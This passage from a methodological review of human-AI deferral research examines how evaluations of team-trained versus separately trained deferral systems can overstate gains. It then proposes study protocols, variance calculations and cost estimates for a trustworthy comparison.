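The same calculation is less favorable to the learned methods that Bary and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10H. The pre-trained Verma method beat the training-free rule by 0.29 points, but it deferred every image, while the rule deferred 58% on average. Its advantage disappears if each query counts as 0.007 errors, or one error per 145 queries. On their skin-lesion data, the training-free rule used the experts more.

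Mozannar and Sontag have a good answer to this objection. Their experiment did not penalize queries, so the baseline could defer any number of times. If it deferred too little, that was a fault in the baseline. But the fault could lie entirely in its deferral rule rather than in how its classifier was trained.

The published averages are not enough to determine which system would be more accurate at equal coverage. To match the team-trained system's coverage, the baseline would have to hand over another 27.8% of the images to the annotator. Suppose the annotator is right on 96.3% of them, which is the annotator's estimated accuracy on all the images the baseline kept. If the baseline chose the extra images at random, its accuracy would rise by less than 0.1 points. The classifier's errors on the images it kept amount to 3.1% of all images. If the extra images included every one of those errors,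 the baseline would gain 3.1 points and lose 1.0 to the annotator's mistakes, for a net gain of 2.1. The true gain must lie between these extremes, and a gain above 1.2 points would reverse the result.

In the same experiment, Mozannar and Sontag trained a third system on the 50,000 images without annotations, then fine-tuned it on the annotated images to learn when to defer. It reached 96.03% at 61% coverage, achieving 0.94 of the 1.20-point gain even though the main stage of its training used no information about the annotator. Most of the gain may therefore come from learning the deferral rule well, although the fine-tuning could also have improved the classifier.

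### Thresholds set on the test data

In their chest X-ray experiment, Mozannar and Sontag compared systems at equal coverage. They sorted the test images by each system's deferral score and set the threshold so that the system kept exactly the desired share of them. Zhang and colleagues object that this is impractical because all the test cases must be available before the first decision. A hospital has to decide about each patient as they arrive.

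The procedure introduces little bias on a dataset of this size. It uses the scores of the test images but not their labels. With more than 20,000 test images, a threshold taken from a validation set of the same size would usually give coverage within about a percentage point of the target. On a test set of 200 cases, the coverage could easily miss the target by five points or more.

Reporting the highest point on the curve is more concerning, because finding that point does require the labels. Mozannar and Sontag report both the difference between the two systems' highest areas under the ROC curve and the difference averaged over all coverages. The table shows both differences for two of their simulated radiologists, averaged here over the five conditions.

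| Simulated radiologist | Difference between highest areas | Average difference over all coverages |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 70% of all X-rays | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Always right if a support device is visible, otherwise right 70% of the time | 0.027 | 0.015 |

The specialist almost quadruples the advantage of team training on the first measure, but increases it by less than half on the second. Selection on the test set is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference, since both systems had the same freedom and neighbouring points on a curve share nearly all their cases. The two measures apply to different situations, the first to an organisation that can choose any coverage and the second to one whose coverage depends on how many experts are available. A paper that reported only one measure would give a very different impression of how much the expert matters, depending on which it reported.

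Zhang and colleagues identify a further problem with these curves. They trained their own system twice on the Chaoyang images, once for a coverage of 20% and once for 60%, and then moved the threshold to draw a full curve for each. The curves were quite different. A researcher who trains several versions and shows only the best curve therefore makes the method look better than any single version chosen in advance. They also report that small changes to the setting that balances accuracy against query cost often push earlier methods to 0% or 100% coverage. Their solution is to add a penalty during training:

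$$\beta\,\big[\max(0,\;\varepsilon-\bar g)\big]^2$$

Here ε is the target coverage and *ḡ* is the average probability that the model answers alone. The weight β grows during training, so the system first learns to be accurate and then moves towards the target.

Mozannar and colleagues also drew their 2023 curves by moving thresholds on the test set, but they marked the point each system reached with its own threshold. Readers can therefore see how each system performs when its threshold isn't chosen using the test data.

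### Weak baselines

Dang and colleagues compared their online method on CIFAR-10H with a baseline that keeps the classifier's answer if its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise asks a randomly chosen expert. Each expert was reliable on only four classes, so choosing at random makes little use of their expertise. The comparison shows that the new method learns whom to ask, but not how it compares with a simple rule that tracks each expert's successes.

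Sometimes the baseline can use fewer experts than the new system. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with methods that can use only one fixed expert. When they added a pathologist with 99% accuracy to the Chaoyang experiment, the scores of the three single-expert methods rose by 1.2 to 2.2 points, while an older multi-expert method gained 4.9 points and the new system gained 4.1. Some of the gap between the two kinds of method must come from access to the best pathologist. The older multi-expert method is the fairer comparison, and the new system beat it by 1.0 points.

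Mozannar and colleagues took more care than most in their 2023 benchmark. On each dataset, they trained all the methods with the same learning rate and number of epochs, and chose the best epoch on validation data. They tuned α for both their own loss and the 2020 loss, and published the code for the datasets and baselines. They also reported results unfavorable to their own method. On two of the four chest X-ray tasks, no system beat the human alone, and theirs deferred every case.

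Even this benchmark does not compare methods perfectly equally, because using the same learning rate can leave one loss better tuned than another. Adapting a method to new data can also change the method. The method of Okati and colleagues trains the classifier only on cases where its loss is lower than the human's, and the original version uses estimated probabilities for the human's answers. The benchmark had only the answers themselves, so Mozannar and colleagues counted each one as right or wrong. If applied literally, this rule would train the classifier only on cases that it already gets right and the human gets wrong, which would be a considerable handicap.

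### Scores in later re-runs

If researchers tune their own methods more carefully than their rivals', a method should score better in the paper that introduced it than in later ones. This is hard to check because papers rarely use the same data in the same way.

Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 loss allows the most direct comparison. On CIFAR-10H, it reached 96.3% in the original paper and 95.1% when Montreuil and colleagues re-ran it in 2026. The 1.2-point difference happens to equal the gain the original paper reported over separate training. But the lower score is not evidence that the original result was wrong, because the experiments differed. The original trained a whole network on about 55,000 images and used one simulated annotator. The re-run froze a weaker network, trained only its final outputs and used twenty annotators, and the loss is known to perform worse with many annotators.

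The two papers test PiCCE on different datasets, but their results on its main claim can still be compared. In *When More Experts Hurt*, PiCCE's error hardly changed as the number of experts grew. Montreuil and colleagues, a rival group, found the same on CIFAR-10, where PiCCE scored 85.8%, 86.0% and 85.9% with 8, 16 and 32 experts. Their re-run added a plain classifier, which beat PiCCE by about five points each time.

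Two re-runs of the same method can also give different results. In experiments by Bary and colleagues, the Verma method scored at least 99.5% on CIFAR-10H. Montreuil and colleagues tested both its one-vs-all and softmax versions with five annotators. Neither version can have scored more than about 95.9%, the best result for any older loss in their tests. The gap of at least 3.6 points is several times larger than most reported gains. The choice of experts probably explains much of it. Bary and colleagues included an expert with 98.95% accuracy, and their version of the method deferred every image.

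The oldest loss, from the 2018 mixture-of-experts method, has the most uneven record. Mozannar and Sontag found that their version of the method never deferred on CIFAR-10, but on their synthetic data it trailed their new loss by only 2.0 points, so it must have beaten separate training by about 4.4 points. The CIFAR-10 result alone would make the method look useless.

Re-runs are not neutral either, because nearly all of them come from papers that propose a competing method, and their authors have the same incentive to make their own system look good. A low score in a re-run may mean that the original paper overstated the method's performance or that the later one understated it. Mozannar and Sontag are an exception, since they co-wrote the 2023 paper that showed their own 2020 loss failing on data with a perfect linear solution.

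### Audits of neighbouring fields

Other areas of machine learning have had more systematic checks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated language models that other groups had trained to solve mathematical problems, using the same software and hardware throughout and ten seeds for the smallest benchmarks.

The reported gains for Open-RS, a group of three models, were 10–15%. In the re-evaluation, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions, and the model they started from scored 28.7%. The largest difference is less than one standard error. DeepScaleR, built from the same starting model, scored 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points or about three standard errors. It also scored higher than the starting model on the following year's competition.

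Small benchmarks caused much of the problem. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds, and a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points. Changing the computing cluster moved some scores by up to 8 points. The deferral experiments with several thousand test images are much more stable, so the failure rate among language models should not be applied to them.

Medical imaging is a closer match. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. Of these, 126 were about classifying images and 221 about segmentation, or outlining structures such as tumours. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance. In classification, the median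 improvement in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images.

The researchers then estimated the probability that each paper's top-ranked method was no better than the second. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% and 25% of them, respectively. The 86% includes papers whose claims are probably right, such as any with a 6% chance of being wrong. The researchers lacked the original predictions, so they estimated from other datasets how often two methods are right on the same images. Their conclusions held when they varied that estimate.

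The method is easy to apply to deferral. If every size of gain is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true gain is zero or negative is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{d/n}}\right)$$

where Δ is the measured gain, *d* is the discordant fraction and *n* is the number of test cases. A one-point gain on 500 images at *d* = 0.10 gives 24%. On the 240 test images of ImageNet-16H, it gives 31%. The hate-speech gain of 0.49 points gives about 9%, or 3% if *d* is 0.05. For the 1.2-point gain on CIFAR-10H, the probability is only about 0.2%, even with the highest *d* that the error rates allow. All of these cover only the luck of the test cases. They take no account of the choice of expert, unequal coverage or selection among several versions.

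Christodoulou and colleagues also calculated that, for a one-point gain in accuracy, the probability falls below 5% only with a test set at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images. The formula gives 4,000 images at a *d* of about 0.15.

### What can be inferred about publication bias

There seems to be no comparable audit of learning to defer. The nearest substitutes are the re-runs above, which cover only methods that researchers chose to publish. If a team finds that joint training doesn't help and drops the project, its result is not published.

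The size of the resulting bias depends on which results journals and authors filter out. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 points and each study measures it with a standard error of 0.5. If only positive gains are published, the published average is 0.64 points. If only statistically significant gains are published, it rises to the 1.25 points already calculated for tests with low power. Deferral papers seldom test for significance, so the milder filter is probably closer to what happens. But even with that filter, the published average would be 0.4 points if the true gain were zero.

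Some unfavourable results do get published. Mozannar and Sontag reported a tie on hate speech, and Bary and colleagues reported that their rule lost to a learned method on CIFAR-10H. But both papers also reported favourable results, and a paper with a tie in one of several experiments is much easier to publish than one that finds only a tie.

A funnel plot, the usual statistical check for unpublished null results, would be hard to interpret here. It plots each study's effect against its standard error. If the small, noisy studies show larger effects than the big ones, unpublished null results are a likely reason. In learning to defer, small studies could show larger gains even without selective reporting, because team training should help most when models are simple and training data is scarce. Many papers also report no standard error for the gain, so the plot would leave them out.

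## What a trustworthy estimate would require

### The quantity to estimate

A typical paper estimates how much better one system did than another with the experts, cases and coverage of its own experiment. Someone deciding whether team training is worth the trouble needs a more general number, the average gain over separate training for new cases and new experts. In symbols,

$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{e,s}\big[A_{\text{team}}(e,s,c)-A_{\text{sep}}(e,s,c)\big]$$

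Here *A* is a system's accuracy on new cases, *e* is an expert drawn at random from a population, *s* is a training seed, and *c* is a coverage that both systems share.

To complete the definition, the researchers have to name a population specific enough to sample, such as radiologists who read chest X-rays in Belgian hospitals, rather than "experts" in general. They also have to decide whether each new expert supplies labels to train a system of their own or works with a system trained on other people's answers, because team training could help in one case and not the other.

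The baseline should model the expert's errors as well as the classifier's, and researchers should tune it as thoroughly as the team-trained system. Comparing the systems at equal coverage suits an organisation with a fixed number of experts. One that buys expert time as needed should instead set the costs of errors and queries in advance, let each system operate at its own coverage, and compare total costs.

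### Experts, seeds and test cases

The experts, the training runs and the test cases all add uncertainty. With *E* experts, *S* seeds and *n* test cases, the variance of the estimated gain is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{E}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{d}{n}$$

where σ<sub>E</sub> is the standard deviation of the gain from expert to expert, σ<sub>S</sub> is the standard deviation from seed to seed, and *d*/*n* is the paired error for a small gain, with *d* the discordant fraction.

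The table applies this formula to two designs, assuming 1.0 point for σ<sub>E</sub>, 0.4 points for σ<sub>S</sub> and 0.10 for *d*. The expert value, σ<sub>E</sub>, is lower than the rough 1.4 points for CIFAR-10H annotators because retraining the system for each person should narrow the spread. The three terms are in squared percentage points, so *d*/*n* is multiplied by 10,000.

| | Small study | Large study |
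|---|---|---|
| Experts, seeds, test cases | 1, 5, 240 | 20, 10, 8,000 |
| Expert term | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Seed term | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Test-case term | 4.17 | 0.125 |
| Standard error (points) | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| 95% margin (points) | 4.5 | 0.9 |

Test cases account for most of the variance in both designs, 80% in the small study and 65% in the large one. But adding cases to the small study has a limited benefit if it still has only one expert. With 8,000 cases, the margin falls to 2.1 points, and the expert then accounts for 86% of the variance. Adding 19 experts without adding cases reduces the margin only to 4.0 points.

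On these assumptions, seeds contribute little to the margin of error, although they are what many papers vary. Using ten seeds instead of five in the large study narrows the margin by less than 0.04 points. In the small study, an error bar calculated only from the variation between seeds would give a margin of about 0.35 points, a thirteenth of the real one.

Even the large study has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain is at least 1.2 points, or 1.0 if *d* is 0.05.

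The formula leaves out interactions between training runs, experts and cases. One training run may suit some experts better than others, or get a different set of cases right. An expert's strengths may also matter only on certain cases. *d*/*n* is about right if each expert answers a separate set of cases, but it overstates the error if every expert answers every case, because averaging over experts then cancels part of the case-level noise. The formula also leaves out variation from the choice of training data, which researchers can include only by changing the training set between runs.

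### A study protocol

A study that estimates θ would go through these steps:

1. Fix the analysis before looking at any test results. The plan names the population, the main comparison, the coverage or query price, the statistical model and the rules for excluding data, and a simulation or formula sets the size of the study.
2. Give both methods the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of settings to try, the same validation data, the same expert labels and the same pretrained starting point. The baseline's budget has to cover its deferral rule as well as its classifier.
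3. Keep some experts out of all development work. If the final system learns from each expert's own labels, the held-out experts supply those labels only after the researchers have frozen every setting.
4. Run the methods in pairs, with the same split, seed and recorded expert answers for both. Set the deferral thresholds on validation data.
5. Analyse the paired differences with a mixed-effects model that treats experts, seeds and cases as random.
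6. Release the predictions for every test case.
7. Report every planned result, including ties and losses, and label all other analyses as exploratory.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, planned a user study of deferral in a similar way. Their simulations showed that 210 participants would give 84% power to detect a small effect. They recruited 300 and kept 226 after excluding people who had left the browser tab more than once. One comparison became significant when they included all 300, so the exclusion rule can change a result.

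For the model in step 5, let *D<sub>esi</sub>* be 1 if only the team-trained system gets case *i* right with expert *e* and seed *s*, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$D_{esi}=\theta+u_e+v_s+w_i+\varepsilon_{esi}$$

where *u*, *v* and *w* are random effects for the expert, the seed and the case. The standard error of θ then allows for all three. Pesenti and colleagues used a related model, a logistic regression with random effects for the participant and the image. Random effects of that kind capture how accurate each person is, but not how much the gain varies from person to person. Taking differences between the two systems first solves this problem.

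The released file needs a row for each combination of case, expert and seed, with the true label, both classifiers' predictions, both deferral scores and the expert's answer. Anyone could then recalculate the gain at a different coverage or query price. The file also has to identify each expert, if only by number. Alves and colleagues list this as a requirement for training data, because a system cannot model an expert without knowing which answers are theirs. Without these identifiers, nobody could estimate σ<sub>E</sub> from the test results either.

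### Combining results across papers

A meta-analysis could pool smaller studies. If study *j* reports a gain *g<sub>j</sub>* with standard error *s<sub>j</sub>*, the usual random-effects estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{s_j^2+\tau^2}$$

Precise studies get more weight. The standard deviation τ measures how much the true gain differs between studies, which in this field use different experts, models and data.

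The two main results with human labels from 2020 show how much τ matters. The gains are 0.49 points on hate speech (standard error 0.36) and 1.20 points on CIFAR-10H (standard error 0.49). These standard errors are corrected for overlapping splits and assume that the published ± figures are standard deviations. If τ is zero, meaning the true gain is the same in both, the pooled estimate is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.3. If τ is 0.5 points, the estimate is 0.8 and the interval runs from −0.1 to 1.7, which includes zero. Two studies are far too few to estimate τ.

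A trustworthy estimate would require the paired gain and its standard error from every study, the coverage of both systems, and the number of experts. Published tables rarely include the standard error. On the skin-lesion data of Bary and colleagues, for example, the training-free rule beat the pre-trained Verma method by 0.43 points with ResNet-18, but the table gives only each method's standard deviation, 0.87 and 0.30. The standard deviation of the difference could be 0.92 points if the two methods' results are uncorrelated, or 0.57 if they are perfectly correlated. If τ is zero, the same result would get 2.6 times as much weight in the second case as in the first.

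Pooling also has to account for shared data. Many papers use the same 10,000 images from CIFAR-10H, so their samples of cases are not independent. An extra random effect for each dataset would account for this if the analyst has several datasets. Per-case predictions would be better still, because the analyst could match the coverage of the two systems in every study before combining the results.

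### A causal framework for deferral

Palomba and colleagues analyse deferral as medical researchers analyse a treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes, the result if the model answers and the result if the expert answers. The effect of deferring the case is the difference between them. What an evaluator can learn depends on whether the model's predictions are available for deferred cases.

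A platform that screens posts for hate speech can run its model on every post, including those it sends to human moderators. The evaluator then knows both the model's and the moderator's outcome for each deferred post, and can calculate the average effect on deferred cases as the moderators' accuracy minus the model's. The same calculation works for any subgroup, such as patients of one sex in a medical application.

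Sometimes the model's predictions on deferred cases are missing, perhaps because the owner of the system will not share them with an auditor. The evaluator can then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it. If *T* is 1 when the final answer is right, *K* is the deferral score and κ is the threshold, the estimated effect is

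$$\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]-\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]$$

This identifies the effect of deferral only for cases at the threshold. It requires the accuracy of both the model and the expert to change smoothly with the score. The method could fail if experts try harder on cases they know the model has deferred.

The researchers tested seven systems on one synthetic and four real datasets, and corrected for 665 significance tests. For the most accurate system on each dataset, the average effect on deferred cases usually grew with coverage, since a system that defers few cases can choose those where the expert's advantage over the model is largest. At 90% coverage, the effect was about 40 points on the synthetic data and 30 on hate speech. On chest X-rays, it peaked at 21 points. On Galaxy Zoo, deferral lowered accuracy at most coverages, and the small benefits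 at 80% and 90% were not significant after the correction.

On the X-rays, the effect reached 26 points for men and was smaller and not significant for women. This is not enough evidence for Palomba and colleagues' conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women. That conclusion should rest on a test of the difference between the two groups, and at 80% coverage the test set has only about 175 deferred images for both sexes together.

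On the synthetic data, the estimated effect at the threshold changed sign as expected. It was −36 points at 20% coverage, where the system deferred cases that its model handled better, and +49 points at 60%, where it kept cases that the expert handled better. System accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% coverage. The estimates there were not significant after the correction, but they were still about 30 points or larger, so the effect may not have been near zero. On the real data, most estimates were not significant, partly because the test sets were small. The researchers also looked for jumps at false thresholds, where there should be none, and found some on Galaxy Zoo, so the Galaxy Zoo estimates are doubtful.

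The framework measures how much deferral helps a model that has already been trained, and deferral can help a lot because the model is bad. On the X-rays at 90% coverage, the effect was 89 points for a system trained with the asymmetric softmax loss and 18 for one trained with the 2023 loss of Mozannar and colleagues. But the asymmetric softmax classifier was 32 points less accurate over the whole test set. If training a model as part of a team made it less accurate on the cases likely to be deferred, the effect would be larger for the same reason, even if the team as a whole were no better.

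The published accuracies allow a comparison between team and separate training because the researchers set every system to the same nine target coverages, from 10% to 90%. The next table gives the gain, in percentage points, of four team-trained systems over the separate-training baseline, averaged over those coverages, for the synthetic data and three of the real datasets.

| Data | Test cases | 2020 loss | One-vs-all | 2023 loss | Asymmetric softmax |
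|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10,000 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +2.6 | +4.1 |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Hate speech | 5,000 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2,000 | −1.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Eleven of the twelve averages on real data are zero or negative. Okati and colleagues' method, a fifth team-trained system, trailed the baseline by 3 to 7 points on the same data. The 2020 loss beat separate training by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10H in its original paper, but trails it by 0.9 points here.

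These figures suggest that matching coverage can remove a gain of the usual size. They do not show that separate training is better, because they come from a single split, with training settings taken from earlier papers, and with 2,000 test images the margin of error at any one coverage is more than a percentage point. On the synthetic data, where Palomba and colleagues used linear models, the two newest losses kept a clear lead.

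### From recorded answers to live experts

Almost all of these experiments reuse answers that people gave earlier, usually while labelling a whole dataset. In practice, the expert would see only the deferred cases and might answer them differently.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether people's accuracy depends on what they are told about a model's deferral. They showed 198 participants wildlife camera photographs that a model had deferred and asked whether an animal was present. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model and 61.9% when told that it had deferred. Showing them the model's prediction lowered their accuracy, mainly because it misled them on photographs that the model had got wrong.

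A 3.5-point difference from one line of text is large for this literature. In the 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10H, the team-trained system deferred more images than the baseline, by 28% of the total. If a message made the annotator 3.5 points more accurate on every deferred image, the gain from team training would rise by about one point, with no change to either system. But Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for other datasets.

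Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 196 people classify distorted photographs. Some received a random selection, and others received only images that a model had deferred, with or without being told so. People did better on the deferred images, and knowing about the deferral made no difference. The researchers attribute the improvement to participants' greater confidence in their own ability. But the model had picked images that it predicted people would get right, so previously recorded answers to the same images would probably have shown much of the same improvement.

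The mix of deferred cases can also affect human accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues found that when one class is rare in the training data, deferral rules send a disproportionate share of that class to the human. They asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not. People were right on 79% of the smooth galaxies when one in ten images was smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when nine in ten were. Participants seem to have expected a more even mix and adjusted their answers to fit it. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and about 65% with either skewed set.

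Replayed labels and the causal framework both assume that a person's answer to one case does not depend on which other cases the system defers, and this result undermines that assumption. Such dependence could also bias a comparison between methods. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of galaxy rare in training, that class rose to 90% of the images deferred by a team-trained system and 67% of those deferred by a separate-training baseline. Replayed labels would not capture any loss of accuracy caused by the more skewed set. However, the participants were not experts and received no feedback, so professionals who learn what to expect from a system might adapt.

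A replay can also give the system information that it would not have in use. Mou and colleagues, whose deferral rule follows changes in the expert's recent accuracy, gave the system feedback on the expert's answers only for cases it had deferred. Between deferrals, the system keeps the last result it received. They also tested it with late, wrong and missing feedback. Any study of a system that learns from recent answers should likewise limit feedback to deferred cases.

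The most direct check is a live trial in which every expert works with both systems, in separate sessions and in random order, and sees only the cases each system defers. A live trial needs more cases than a replay because people do not always give the same answer to the same case, which raises *d*.

### What it would cost

The large study needs 160,000 answers if all 20 experts answer all 8,000 cases. If each expert instead answers a different 400 cases, it needs only 8,000 answers, and the margin is still about 0.9 points. But the gain for any one expert then has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the study would provide little information about how much experts differ.

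Crowd workers are cheap. Bondi and colleagues paid £7 for 80 images, or about 9p an answer. Pesenti and colleagues paid £1.20 for 150 images plus a few bonuses, or just over 1p for each answer they kept. At those rates, 160,000 answers would cost roughly £2,000 to £14,000. If radiologists take a minute per image and cost £100 an hour, the full set would cost about £267,000 and take each of them more than three weeks of full-time work. Giving each radiologist a separate set of 400 images would cost about £13,000 and take each of them less than seven hours.

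Training can require more expert answers than testing. Bary and colleagues give 11,400 labels per expert as the minimum for learned deferral to beat their rule, so 20 experts would have to supply 228,000 answers. Computing is a smaller obstacle. Training a separate system for each of 20 experts, with ten seeds and two methods, requires 400 runs. The learned methods that Bary and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10H took 15 to 42 minutes each, so 400 runs would take between 100 and 280 hours, plus tuning time.

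Several easier measures would fix part of the problem. Releasing per-case predictions takes almost no effort and lets other people calculate paired errors and match coverage. Tuning the baseline properly takes only computing time. Researchers can also use the 300 test scenarios in FiFAR to check whether the ranking of two methods depends on the experts, but they cannot use its simulated analysts to measure the average gain with real people.

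CIFAR-10H is better suited to this, because its 2,571 annotators have already supplied about 514,000 answers. Researchers could cross-validate both systems and calculate the gain separately for each annotator. With 200 images per person and *d* at 0.08, each gain would have a standard error of 2 points, but there are enough annotators to estimate σ<sub>E</sub> to within roughly 0.15 points if it is near 1.0. The estimate might not carry over to radiology, because the images are easy and the annotators are not specialists, but it would replace the least certain input to the variance formula with a measurement.

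A replay of this kind, at equal coverage and with a well-tuned baseline, is a sensible first step. If the gain is too small to affect the choice of method, a live trial is hard to justify. Otherwise, a trial with a few hundred cases per expert is affordable even with specialists, and would test whether the gain holds when people see only the cases the system defers.
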